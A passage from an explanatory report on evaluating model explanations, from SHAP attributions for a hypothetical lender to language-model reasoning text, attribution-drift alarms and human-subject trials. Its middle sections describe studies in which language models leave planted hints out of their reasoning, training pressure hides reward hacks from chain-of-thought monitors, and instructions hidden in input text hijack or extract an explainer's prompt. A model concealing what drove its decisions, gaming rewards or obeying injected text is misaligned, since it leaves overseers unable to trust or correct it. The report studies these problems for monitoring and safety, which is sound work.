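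The explanations also did not lead directly to fairer models. In a shorter paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that fairness did not significantly improve, and predictions became considerably less accurate, when they dropped the features that tools had identified as the main sources of disparities between groups. Automated searches for a fairer model did better.

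The study's models were simpler and less refined than those lenders use in production. The data provider also hid some feature names, so the researchers could not test the step that turns features into the sentences an applicant reads. Because the true reasons were unknown, they could conclude that a tool did better than random or correlated features, but not that it had found the most important ones.

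### What a pass entitles an operator to say

Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions report at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with the known weaknesses that apply. A lender that uses SHAP on correlated features would have to say so. An operator whose explanations pass could support these statements:

| Test | Statement that a pass supports |
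|---|---|
| Randomisation | The explanation depends on what the model learned. |
| Deletion | Replacing the highest-ranked features in the stated way changes the output more than replacing random ones. |
| Remove-and-retrain | The highest-ranked features contain information that a new model cannot recover from the rest. |
| Planted feature | The method revealed this feature when a model of this kind relied on it, and did not name it when the model did not. |
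| Known ranking | The method recovered the order of importance in artificial data with the stated correlations. |
| Repeated runs | Running the method again on the same case gives much the same list. |
| Agreement between methods | The methods name much the same features, although they may share an error. |
| Look-alike applicants | The model also refuses most people who match the applicant on the named features. |

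Each statement applies only to the model, data and settings that the operator tested, so a lender has to run the tests again after retraining. Most of the results are averages, so a lender can truthfully say that its model refuses 96 per cent of look-alikes and still send a misleading letter to an applicant whose look-alikes were in the other 4 per cent.

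## Tests of explanations written by language models

A language model, which generates text one small piece at a time, can produce explanations in sentences instead of numbers. Suppose the lender gives such a model each application, the credit-bureau record and the lending policy, and the model returns "approve" or "refuse". Four kinds of text could then accompany the decision as the stated reason for it.

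A *rationale* is an explanation the model writes after its answer. *Reasoning text*, often called chain of thought, is the working the model writes before its answer. *Cited sources* are documents the model links to particular sentences, such as a clause of the lending policy. A *narrative* is a language model's explanation of another model, such as a paragraph describing the applicant's SHAP values.

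A language model takes everything it has written so far as input for the next word, so reasoning text written before the answer can affect the answer, while a rationale written afterward cannot. Cited sources and narratives raise separate questions, so each kind of text needs its own test of faithfulness.

### Rationales written after the answer

Researchers usually don't know what caused a language model's answer, so they test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests closed commercial models by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to medical questions. It measures how often the answer differs from the one given without the hint, how often the model picks the hinted option, and how often the explanation refers to the hint. The comparison with the original answer is essential because the model might have chosen B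 without the hint.

The last measure is easy to misread. Suppose a hint changes 20 answers out of 100, and 20 explanations mention the hint. Those explanations could give the real cause of all 20 changed answers or of none, depending on how many of the same cases they cover.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts fragments of text into a model's own reasoning. For a query whose answer would normally include Einstein, the fragment might say to leave him out because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name or, in a more extreme version, because the model hates humans. If Einstein then disappears from the answer, the researchers know why and can check whether the model's explanation gives that reason. The fragments did shape the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence. A loan officer who asks a model why it refused someone may therefore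 get an explanation that omits the reasoning that led to the refusal, even when that reasoning is in the log.

### Planted hints and reasoning text

Researchers test reasoning text in much the same way:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
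4. They check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint, and report the share of these cases in which it does.

In the lender's case, the hint might be a colleague's remark in the file that the application "looks like a refusal". If adding the remark changes the decision from approval to refusal, and the reasoning text discusses only income and arrears, the text omits a cause of the decision.

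The best-known rates come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average, so length is not evidence that a text discloses what influenced the answer.

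Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. Among the influenced answers, the rate at which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

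The lowest rates came from hints that presented an option as the model's own earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and hints that attributed it to a person (53.9 per cent). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in code for grading the answers. The result for hints attributed to a person is a problem for the lender, because a colleague's remark is a hint of that kind.

Small differences between these rates mean little. Young also applied three methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Changing the method could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart, but it could not account for the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent.

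The acknowledgement rates matter because an officer may take a text that mentions nothing improper as a sign that nothing improper happened. Suppose remarks in the file change 100 of the lender's 1,000 decisions, and the reasoning text never mentions a remark that had no effect. At an acknowledgement rate of 40 per cent, 960 texts mention no remark, but 60 of those decisions still depended on one. Reading such a text lowers the probability of an improper influence from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent, which is hardly worth the officer's time. At a rate of 90 per cent, the probability falls to 1.1 per cent. None of these studies used loan applications, so a lender would need to measure the rate for its own model on its own files.

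Some influences also appear in the text much more often than others, which a single average would hide. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

### Faithful steps with a missing cause

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The colleague's remark might lead the model to look harder at the arrears, write a paragraph about them and refuse the loan because of that paragraph. The text would then omit the remark but correctly record the steps that followed. The opposite error is also possible, since a text can mention a hint that had no effect on the answer.

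Another test checks whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then observed whether the answer changed. If the lender's model still refuses the loan after someone deletes the paragraph about arrears from its reasoning, the refusal did not depend on that paragraph. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

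This is a good objection to treating the planted-hint rate as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it does not help the lender much. An officer who wants to know whether a colleague's remark swayed the decision needs an explanation that mentions the remark if it did. One that omits the remark but accurately reports the later steps will make the decision look independent of it.

### Training can change what the text reveals

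A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully describe the model's computation. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can identify particular aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitoring reasoning text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but warned that this advantage might be fragile.

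OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The first is reasoning without writing the reasoning down, and the second is *controllability*, the model's ability to control what its reasoning text shows. Models that predict ordinary text better before further training are also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for a reward, can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

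In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text, and that this control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows the first, general stage). The November study shows that one form of post-training can instead increase this control, so an operator cannot assume that further training will keep the text informative. Outside OpenAI, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which models that predict text better are also consistently better at working without written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

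Developers can also make the reasoning text less informative by rewarding it for looking good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small run that put training pressure on the reasoning text, Google tracked *reward hacks*, solutions that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the text did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while the frequency of words about hacking fell by 61 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning text, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

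A lender could make the same mistake by penalising its model whenever the reasoning text mentioned a postcode. The model might learn to leave the postcode out of the text but still use it in the decision. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other threats that do not require such a penalty, including reasoning that stays in the model's internal values and never becomes text.

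Training can also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose text the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In models with undamaged text, it made unsafe responses easier to predict. But readers can predict an output well from text that omits its cause. If postcodes drove both the refusals and the paragraphs about arrears, a reader could predict the refusals perfectly from paragraphs that never mention postcodes.

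### What the application actually receives

The lender's software may never receive the reasoning text that researchers tested. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares several vendors' documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models return a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens (the pieces of text the model produced while working), but not the text. Anthropic offers the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the setting, and its Fable and Mythos models return nothing by default.

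A summary adds another step that can lose information. If 90 per cent of the relevant reasoning texts include an acknowledgement of a colleague's remark, and the summaries keep it half the time, the officer sees it in only 45 per cent of cases. Results for the full text therefore do not apply to a product that displays summaries.

The answer is an even less reliable account of what influenced the model than the reasoning text. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Part of the gap may arise simply because short answers usually leave out most of the working. The cause makes no difference to the applicant, whose letter will contain only the answer.

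### Cited sources

A cited passage can support a sentence even if the model did not use it to write the sentence. Suppose the model writes that the policy requires refusal above a score of 0.40, and cites clause 4. If clause 4 contains that rule, it supports the sentence, but the model may have taken the figure from another document in the prompt or from its training data, and then found a clause that matched.

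To measure support, a reviewer opens each cited passage and checks whether it establishes the whole sentence. This requires no access to the model. The reviewer reports two rates because some sentences have no citation. The first is the share of citations that fully support their sentence, and the second is the share of all factual sentences that have full support. If a report has 100 factual sentences, 60 have a citation, and 54 of those citations fully support their sentence, the first rate is 90 per cent and the second is 54 per cent.

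Testing whether the model used a clause it cites requires running the model again. The lender could change the cut-off in clause 4 from 0.40 to 0.45 and change nothing else. If the new output gives 0.45, the model used the clause. If it still gives 0.40 and still cites clause 4, the figure came from somewhere else, and the cited clause no longer supports it. Deleting the clause is a weaker test, because the same rule may appear in a second document.

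A model can also use a source that does not support what it writes. For example, it may read clause 4, overlook an exception for existing customers and write a sentence that the clause contradicts. Support matters more than use to an applicant who wants to challenge the refusal, because the applicant can hold the lender to its published policy whatever happened inside the model. However, the applicant has to open the citation to benefit from it. Use matters more to a developer who has just corrected clause 4 and needs the model to follow the new version.

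### Narratives about another model

When a language model describes feature attributions in a paragraph, the attributions may already misrepresent the model that made the prediction, and the language model may also describe them inaccurately. Computational tests of attributions address the first problem. Software can check for the second by comparing the features, signs and order in the paragraph with those in the list of attributions.

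The lender can also change the list and check whether the paragraph changes to match. For the applicant with arrears and a low income, the SHAP values were 0.375 for arrears and 0.225 for income. If the software swaps these values, the new paragraph should mention income first. If it still mentions arrears first, it reflects what people usually write about loans. Even a paragraph with the right order may add a claim that no attribution supports, such as "your arrears show that you are struggling to manage your debts".

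*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested a closely related arrangement. An agent estimates demand on the German electricity grid and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, a language model receives the agent's previous and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and writes one sentence for the operator. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, all well behind the best models of late 2026, and found three kinds of failure.

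First, they added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps in a row. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem, and one described the agent's response to a false reading as routine. The explanations were faithful to the agent's estimate, but the estimate was wrong. In the same way, a correct SHAP value would be faithful to a record that wrongly included someone else's arrears.

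Raval and colleagues consider this their strongest result, but they tested only one size of error, about one and a half times the agent's usual error of 403 megawatts. They did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. If such an alarm would also have missed it, we can learn little about the language models from their failure to report it.

Second, they selected 20 steps at which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction although its own planner ranked an opposite action next. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases (80 per cent), and Gemini did so in 19 (95 per cent). The figures in these justifications were correct, but the text presented a bad action as prudent, for example as a way to smooth demand or save costs.

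The prompt encouraged this, because Raval and colleagues asked the model why the agent had chosen the action and told it to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They reply that real deployments use such prompts, but they did not try a neutral one asking whether the action was justified. They also settled the exact definition of a wrong action after the experiment and have no full record of how they chose the cases. The 80 to 95 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that this kind of prompt can fail badly, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would fail elsewhere.

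Third, they hid instructions in a text field that accompanied the readings. Of five types of attack, one succeeded against GPT-4o, two against Claude and four against Gemini. An attack that extracted earlier contents of the prompt worked on all three. These counts don't give reliable success rates, because the paper does not report enough trials for each attack and its table and chart are inconsistent on some results. But they show that an explanation can open a new route for attackers. A lender that feeds free text from application forms into a narrative generator would face the same risk, whereas a program that only prints two SHAP values would not, because it doesn't follow instructions in text.

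Raval and colleagues suggest remedies, such as giving the language model a second source of demand data, but did not test any of them. They also did not test these sentences on operators, so nobody knows whether an operator would have believed them. They acknowledge that much of their argument depends on the assumption that operators would.

### Language models with built-in attributions

Another approach is to build attribution into the language model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training does not guarantee any connection between a model's written reasoning and the computation behind its answer. Their team at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to attribute its output to words in the input, named concepts and similar training data.

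For the input, the method replaces one token $x^i$ with a mask and measures the change in the output's raw score:

$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(\mathbf{x})-\ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}).$$

This is a deletion test, but the altered input resembles what the model saw in training, because Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words. Like other deletion tests, it can still fail to show that the model used a fact if that fact appears twice in the input.

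For concepts, the team first labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles. The model combines the contributions of its concepts by addition just before it chooses a word:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the score for word $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Suppose the score for "refuse" is 3.5, with 2.0 from a concept for missed payments, 1.0 from one for low income and 0.5 unexplained. Setting the missed-payments concept to zero lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Whether the decision would change also depends on the effect on the score for "approve".

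Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling such a model inherently interpretable:

- The attributed variables take part in computing the output.
- The attribution predicts the effect of changing them, within a stated tolerance.
- Training has prepared the model for those changes.
- The human description of each variable is accurate.
- The attributed variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the model reports the rest.

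The first three requirements concern the model's computation and the last two what people can understand from it. The definition of SHAP values guarantees only the requirement to account for the output, because their shares always add up.

The loss in performance was modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The concept component contains 4 per cent of the parameters. In experiments that varied training computation a thousandfold, the loss did not grow with more computation, and the measures of interpretability improved. Expecting the same at the size of the leading commercial models is an extrapolation.

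The attributions also do not fully explain the model. A concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically exact, but the label would mislead the reader. Similarly, "stable employment" in a lender's model could carry information about age. The concepts also come after the main network, so knowing that "missed payments" added 2.0 does not reveal how the network derived that concept from the application. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to the specified attributions and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Their third attribution finds training examples that the model represents as similar to its output, and they state that similarity does not establish influence.

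### Inferences from sentences and from numbers

A downstream application can check a written reason against other records. If the text refers to two missed payments in March and the credit bureau's record shows none, the lender has grounds to hold the decision back, whether or not the model relied on that claim. A written reason can also state how facts combine, for example that the policy refuses people with arrears only when their income is low. A numerical attribution, such as 0.375 for arrears, gives neither the dates of missed payments nor the rule that connects arrears to income.

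Reasoning text that mentions an improper influence, such as a postcode, is a good reason to investigate. But the postcode may have affected the decision even if the text doesn't mention it. The reason named first may not have counted most, and removing a named fact may not change the decision.

When an exact SHAP calculation varies the missing features independently of the known ones, a nonzero value for a feature proves that the model's output depends on that feature for some combination of inputs, because a feature the model never uses always gets zero. A language model's written explanation doesn't prove this by itself, since the model can write "because of your arrears" without having used the arrears. The application can test this by removing the arrears from the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary.

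## Explanations used as automatic alarms

A lender that logs an attribution with every score soon has more attributions than anyone will read, so it may have software check them. A program can compare this month's attributions with last year's and warn the developers when they differ. It can also check each attribution as it arrives and hold back the score if a forbidden feature ranks too high. The value of such an alarm depends on how often it goes off when nothing is wrong, and on whether it catches faults that a simpler check would miss.

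### Comparing attributions with a reference period

The lender finds out whether a prediction was right only when the borrower repays or defaults, which can take months or years. Until then it has the inputs, the scores and whatever it can compute from them. *Attribution monitoring* uses these to look for trouble in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* sets out a typical procedure:

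1. The operator chooses what fraction of incoming requests to log.
2. At a regular interval, by default every 24 hours, software examines the attributions for the logged requests.
3. It compares them with attributions from the training data or from an earlier period of production.
4. It sends an alert if the difference for a feature passes a threshold.

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a case at Google in October 2019. An alert showed that one feature had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of people, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. Another team's infrastructure migration had left the feature missing from many cases. After an engineer retrained the model, it relied more on two other features and its accuracy recovered. The alert helped, but a count of missing values would probably have exposed the same fault, and the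 paper does not say whether anyone was running one.

Google's method compares the average size of each feature's attribution, ignoring the sign. The cloud platforms of Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft compare rankings instead. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula, called normalized discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

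Here $a(f)$ is the average size of feature $f$'s attribution in the training data. The features $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are in their training order, and $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ are the same features in their live order. The result is 1 if the order has not changed, and AWS raises an alert when it falls below 0.90.

For the invented lender with two features, the SHAP values of all applicants have an average size of 0.10 for income and 0.06 for arrears. If arrears overtake income in the live data, the score is

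$$\frac{0.06+0.10/\log_2 3}{0.10+0.06/\log_2 3}=\frac{0.123}{0.138}\approx0.89.$$

A complete reversal of the order is only just enough to set off the alarm. If a recession doubles the share of applicants with arrears from 10 to 20 per cent, the average attribution sizes become 0.106 for income and 0.087 for arrears, using the original baseline. The order is the same, so the score stays at 1 until the share passes 29 per cent. Google's method would register a change of 0.027 for arrears, enough to pass a threshold of 0.02. But counting the applicants with arrears would reveal the doubling without computing any attributions.

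An alert may also contain little information about the fault. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, an alert's record contains one combined score and does not name a feature, so a developer has to look up which feature's attribution changed. Microsoft still labels its attribution drift monitoring a preview and does not recommend preview features for production, according to *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*. AWS closed its monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says the replacement can detect attribution drift, but its instructions cover only data quality, model quality and bias. The replacement's default alerts depend on the share of inputs that have shifted and, once outcomes arrive, on measures such as accuracy.

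### Attributions against cheaper signals

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for monitoring attributions. Its detector is a second model trained to distinguish new explanations from old ones. If the detector does no better than chance, the first model is treating the new cases much as it treated the old ones.

Shapley values sum to the score minus a fixed average, so two cases with different scores must have different attributions, but cases with the same score can also have different attributions. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of scores stays the same but the attributions change.

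Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in any single input. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2 without altering the distribution of either. With 50,000 samples, a standard statistical test found no difference in either input but overwhelming evidence of a difference in both sets of SHAP values. A detector trained on all the inputs together also found this change, but it raised a false alarm when a feature irrelevant to both the model and the outcome shifted. That shift did not change the attributions.

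An alarm based on attributions ignores changes in a feature the model does not use, which is an advantage only if the outcome does not depend on that feature either. In an example from Taly and Sato, the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, but the model just repeats the first feature. The model is always right in training, where the second feature is always 0, and always wrong in production, where the second feature is always 1. Because the model never uses the second feature, that feature's attribution stays at zero and the alarm does not go off, although a check on the inputs would catch the change immediately.

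Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, looked for cases where performance falls but explanations don't change, by adding noise to the test data of tree models. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 94.7 to 84.6 per cent, but SHAP's top five features stayed in the same order. An estimate of performance based on the model's confidence did indicate the fall, as did a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. On household spending data, that classifier also raised alerts when the AUC had barely moved, while the confidence estimate and the top five attributions correctly stayed steady.

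The ranking has some use as a signal. On data about crime in American communities, heavier noise reduced the AUC by about nine points and completely reordered the top features. Zafar and colleagues propose raising an alert whenever any of several signals changes. Their combined alarm went off in all 22 tests, including those with almost no loss of performance. They did not test it on unchanged data, so the results do not show how often it would raise a false alarm.

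Their result on unfairness is more worrying. They added noise to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by American defendants. The share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 37.8 to 70.4 per cent in the protected group, and from 10.2 to 36.2 per cent in the other group. Age was not among SHAP's top five features before or after they added the noise, so an auditor who relied on that list would not have noticed the change. Measuring these error rates requires knowing who reoffended. But such a steep rise in wrong flags almost certainly meant a large rise in total flags, which a count for each group would have shown without waiting for outcomes.

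An alarm is more useful if it goes off before the model fails. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) explains when attributions can give this warning. Suppose a model can recognise a suspicious network of payments from either of two patterns. If one pattern gradually disappears, the model relies more on the other, and the attributions change while the predictions remain correct. The predictions fail only when the second pattern disappears too.

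They tested this on artificial networks, with 30 runs for each kind of change. They counted the model as failing when its sets of possible labels contained the right one less than 90 per cent of the time. In four kinds of gradual change, the attributions gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps, though in one of the four they did so only after the researchers added a second measure because the first had failed. When both patterns collapsed at once, there was no warning. When links became denser throughout the network, the predictions failed in all 30 runs and the main attribution measure never reacted.

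Szandala and Raczkowski also compared simpler signals, each set to give no false alarms on a harmless change. A measure that compared only the number of links per node gave a median warning of 8 steps, against 3 for the main attribution measure, and it also detected the denser links. The model's uncertainty never gave an early warning. On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial changes, the attribution measure did better, with a median warning of 27 steps and no false alarms in 15 unchanged runs. The simpler measures warned a few steps earlier but had two or three false alarms each. None of the signals warned of the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, a real event in the data.

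### Rules that block single predictions

The lender could also act on each explanation separately. For example, its software could hold back any decision in which the postcode ranks among the top three features. This rule will catch some cases in which the model relied heavily on the postcode, but it will miss cases in which the model used a proxy for it, such as the branch where the applicant banks. It can also miss the postcode itself if the software stores it as ten columns with an attribution of 0.03 each. Together the columns account for 0.30 of the score, but none may reach the top three. Taly and Sato recommend adding up the attributions of related features, which solves the problem of the split postcode but not that of proxies.

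Whether the rule blocks an output also depends on the explanation method. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a classifier that identifies faults in a simulated chemical plant. For one feed fault, which the classifier recognised with 99 per cent accuracy, SHAP gave the most weight to the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while Integrated Gradients gave the most to the temperature and flow of the reactor's cooling water. A rule that blocked outputs whenever a reactor reading ranked first would therefore act under Integrated Gradients but not under SHAP. The study used the attributions to locate faults that the classifier had already detected, which is easier than finding the classifier's own mistakes.

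The lender can instead check whether the postcode changed a decision by rerunning the model with a few other postcodes, although this does not detect stand-ins either. If the model should not use the postcode at all, the lender can remove it before training.

Another possible rule blocks a prediction when its explanation is unstable. The software might compute the explanation several times, with slightly altered inputs or new random samples, and hold the case back if the top features change. A typical LIME rerun on credit data replaced about one of the top five features, so a rule that required identical lists would hold back many sound decisions. Exact SHAP values for trees have no sampling noise, but the rule could still hold back sound decisions about applicants whose data fall close to a tree's split point.

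Neither rule would catch a refusal based on a stranger's arrears, which gets the same stable explanation as a correct one.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most predictions by a useful model are right, so even a fairly selective alarm goes off mainly for right ones. As an illustration, suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions, of which 2,000 are wrong, and an alarm flags 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones:

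| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Right predictions | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 89,000 | 100,000 |

About one flag in nine marks a real error. At five minutes per flag, checking them all takes more than 900 hours, and the alarm still misses 800 errors. If the software blocks flagged outputs without review, it blocks 9,800 correct predictions along with 1,200 wrong ones. With a better model that makes only 200 errors, the same alarm would raise 10,100 flags, and only one in 84 would mark an error.

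Whether this alarm is worth having depends on what the lender already checks. Suppose the lender also flags the 11,000 predictions in which the model is least confident, which takes almost no extra work, and this catches 1,200 errors too. Of the 89,000 predictions that pass, 0.9 per cent are wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the attribution alarm's flags fall among them. If these include 45 errors, the alarm has done no better there than random selection. If they include 400, it has halved the number of missed errors but required 5,000 more reviews. The alarm's overall detection rate is 60 per cent in both scenarios, so that rate cannot show whether the alarm is worth adding. The lender can find out by counting the additional errors it catches in past cases with known outcomes.

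### When an attribution alarm adds information

Software computes an attribution from the model, the input and the baseline, so the attribution adds no information and can only make a change easier to see. It barely helps with a model that adds up weighted features. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the feature's distance from its average, so any shift in the SHAP value is the shift in the feature multiplied by the weight. A lender with such a model can monitor the inputs directly, focusing on those with large weights, instead of computing SHAP values.

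Attributions are more useful when a model has hundreds of inputs and combines them in complicated ways. Input checks will then raise many alerts about features that hardly affect the scores, and attributions can help developers decide which to investigate first. They can also show that the reasons behind the scores have changed when the distribution of scores looks normal. The lender can monitor inputs and scores continuously and compute attributions only for a sample of predictions, or only after an alarm that needs less computation has gone off. *ShapShift* (2026) takes the second approach. It starts from an observed change in the average prediction and divides that change among shifts in particular groups of cases, for example in the mix of people applying for loans.

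There is little evidence for any of these arrangements in real use. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool of any kind. They found that 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The few comparisons described above between attributions and simpler signals mostly use artificial data or artificial changes, so they are better evidence of which faults an alarm can miss than of how often it will miss them.

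Alarms that work without outcomes cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If a large employer closes and borrowers with the same incomes and records begin to default twice as often, the inputs, the scores, the model's confidence and the attributions can all stay the same. The lender will learn of the change from missed repayments. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot find such a change or predict a loss of accuracy.

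## Experiments on people's decisions with and without explanations

Most explanations on live predictions are meant for a person to read. Two coloured bars beside a score of 0.80 may lead a loan officer to decide better, worse, or just as well but more slowly. To find out which, researchers give people the same predictions with and without explanations and count their mistakes.

### What to compare

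A useful experiment compares at least three conditions, in which people decide alone, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and its explanation. Only the difference between the last two measures the explanation's effect. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise a well-known trial of SHAP for leaving out the prediction-only condition. In that trial, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than they did alone, but they might have done just as well without the explanations.

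Researchers also need to score right and wrong predictions separately, to distinguish *over-reliance* (accepting a wrong prediction) from *under-reliance* (rejecting a right one). Suppose the lender's model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, an officer accepts 72 of the right predictions and overrules six of the ten wrong ones, which makes 78 right decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 81 of the right predictions but overrules only four of the wrong ones, which makes 85. Accuracy has risen by seven percentage points, but the officer now accepts six of the model's errors instead of four, which is a worse result for a lender that added the explanations to catch those errors.

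Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In a more recent study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at those cases. These figures concern suggestions in general and show how much harm a good explanation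 could prevent.

### Clinicians with faulty advice

A randomised trial with 457 American clinicians tested explanations directly as a protection against a biased model. The clinicians read short case histories of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw a model's predictions for six of the cases, and for three of those six the researchers used a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. It changed as follows:

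| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points before rounding (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made matters slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse with the biased model and its explanations than with no model.

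People can only benefit from an explanation if they look at it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite. Each physician examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed a recommended dose with four explanations around it:

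- how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three most influential training cases

The physicians could then change their prescriptions. The recommendations were invented, and for two of the six patients they were dangerously high or low.

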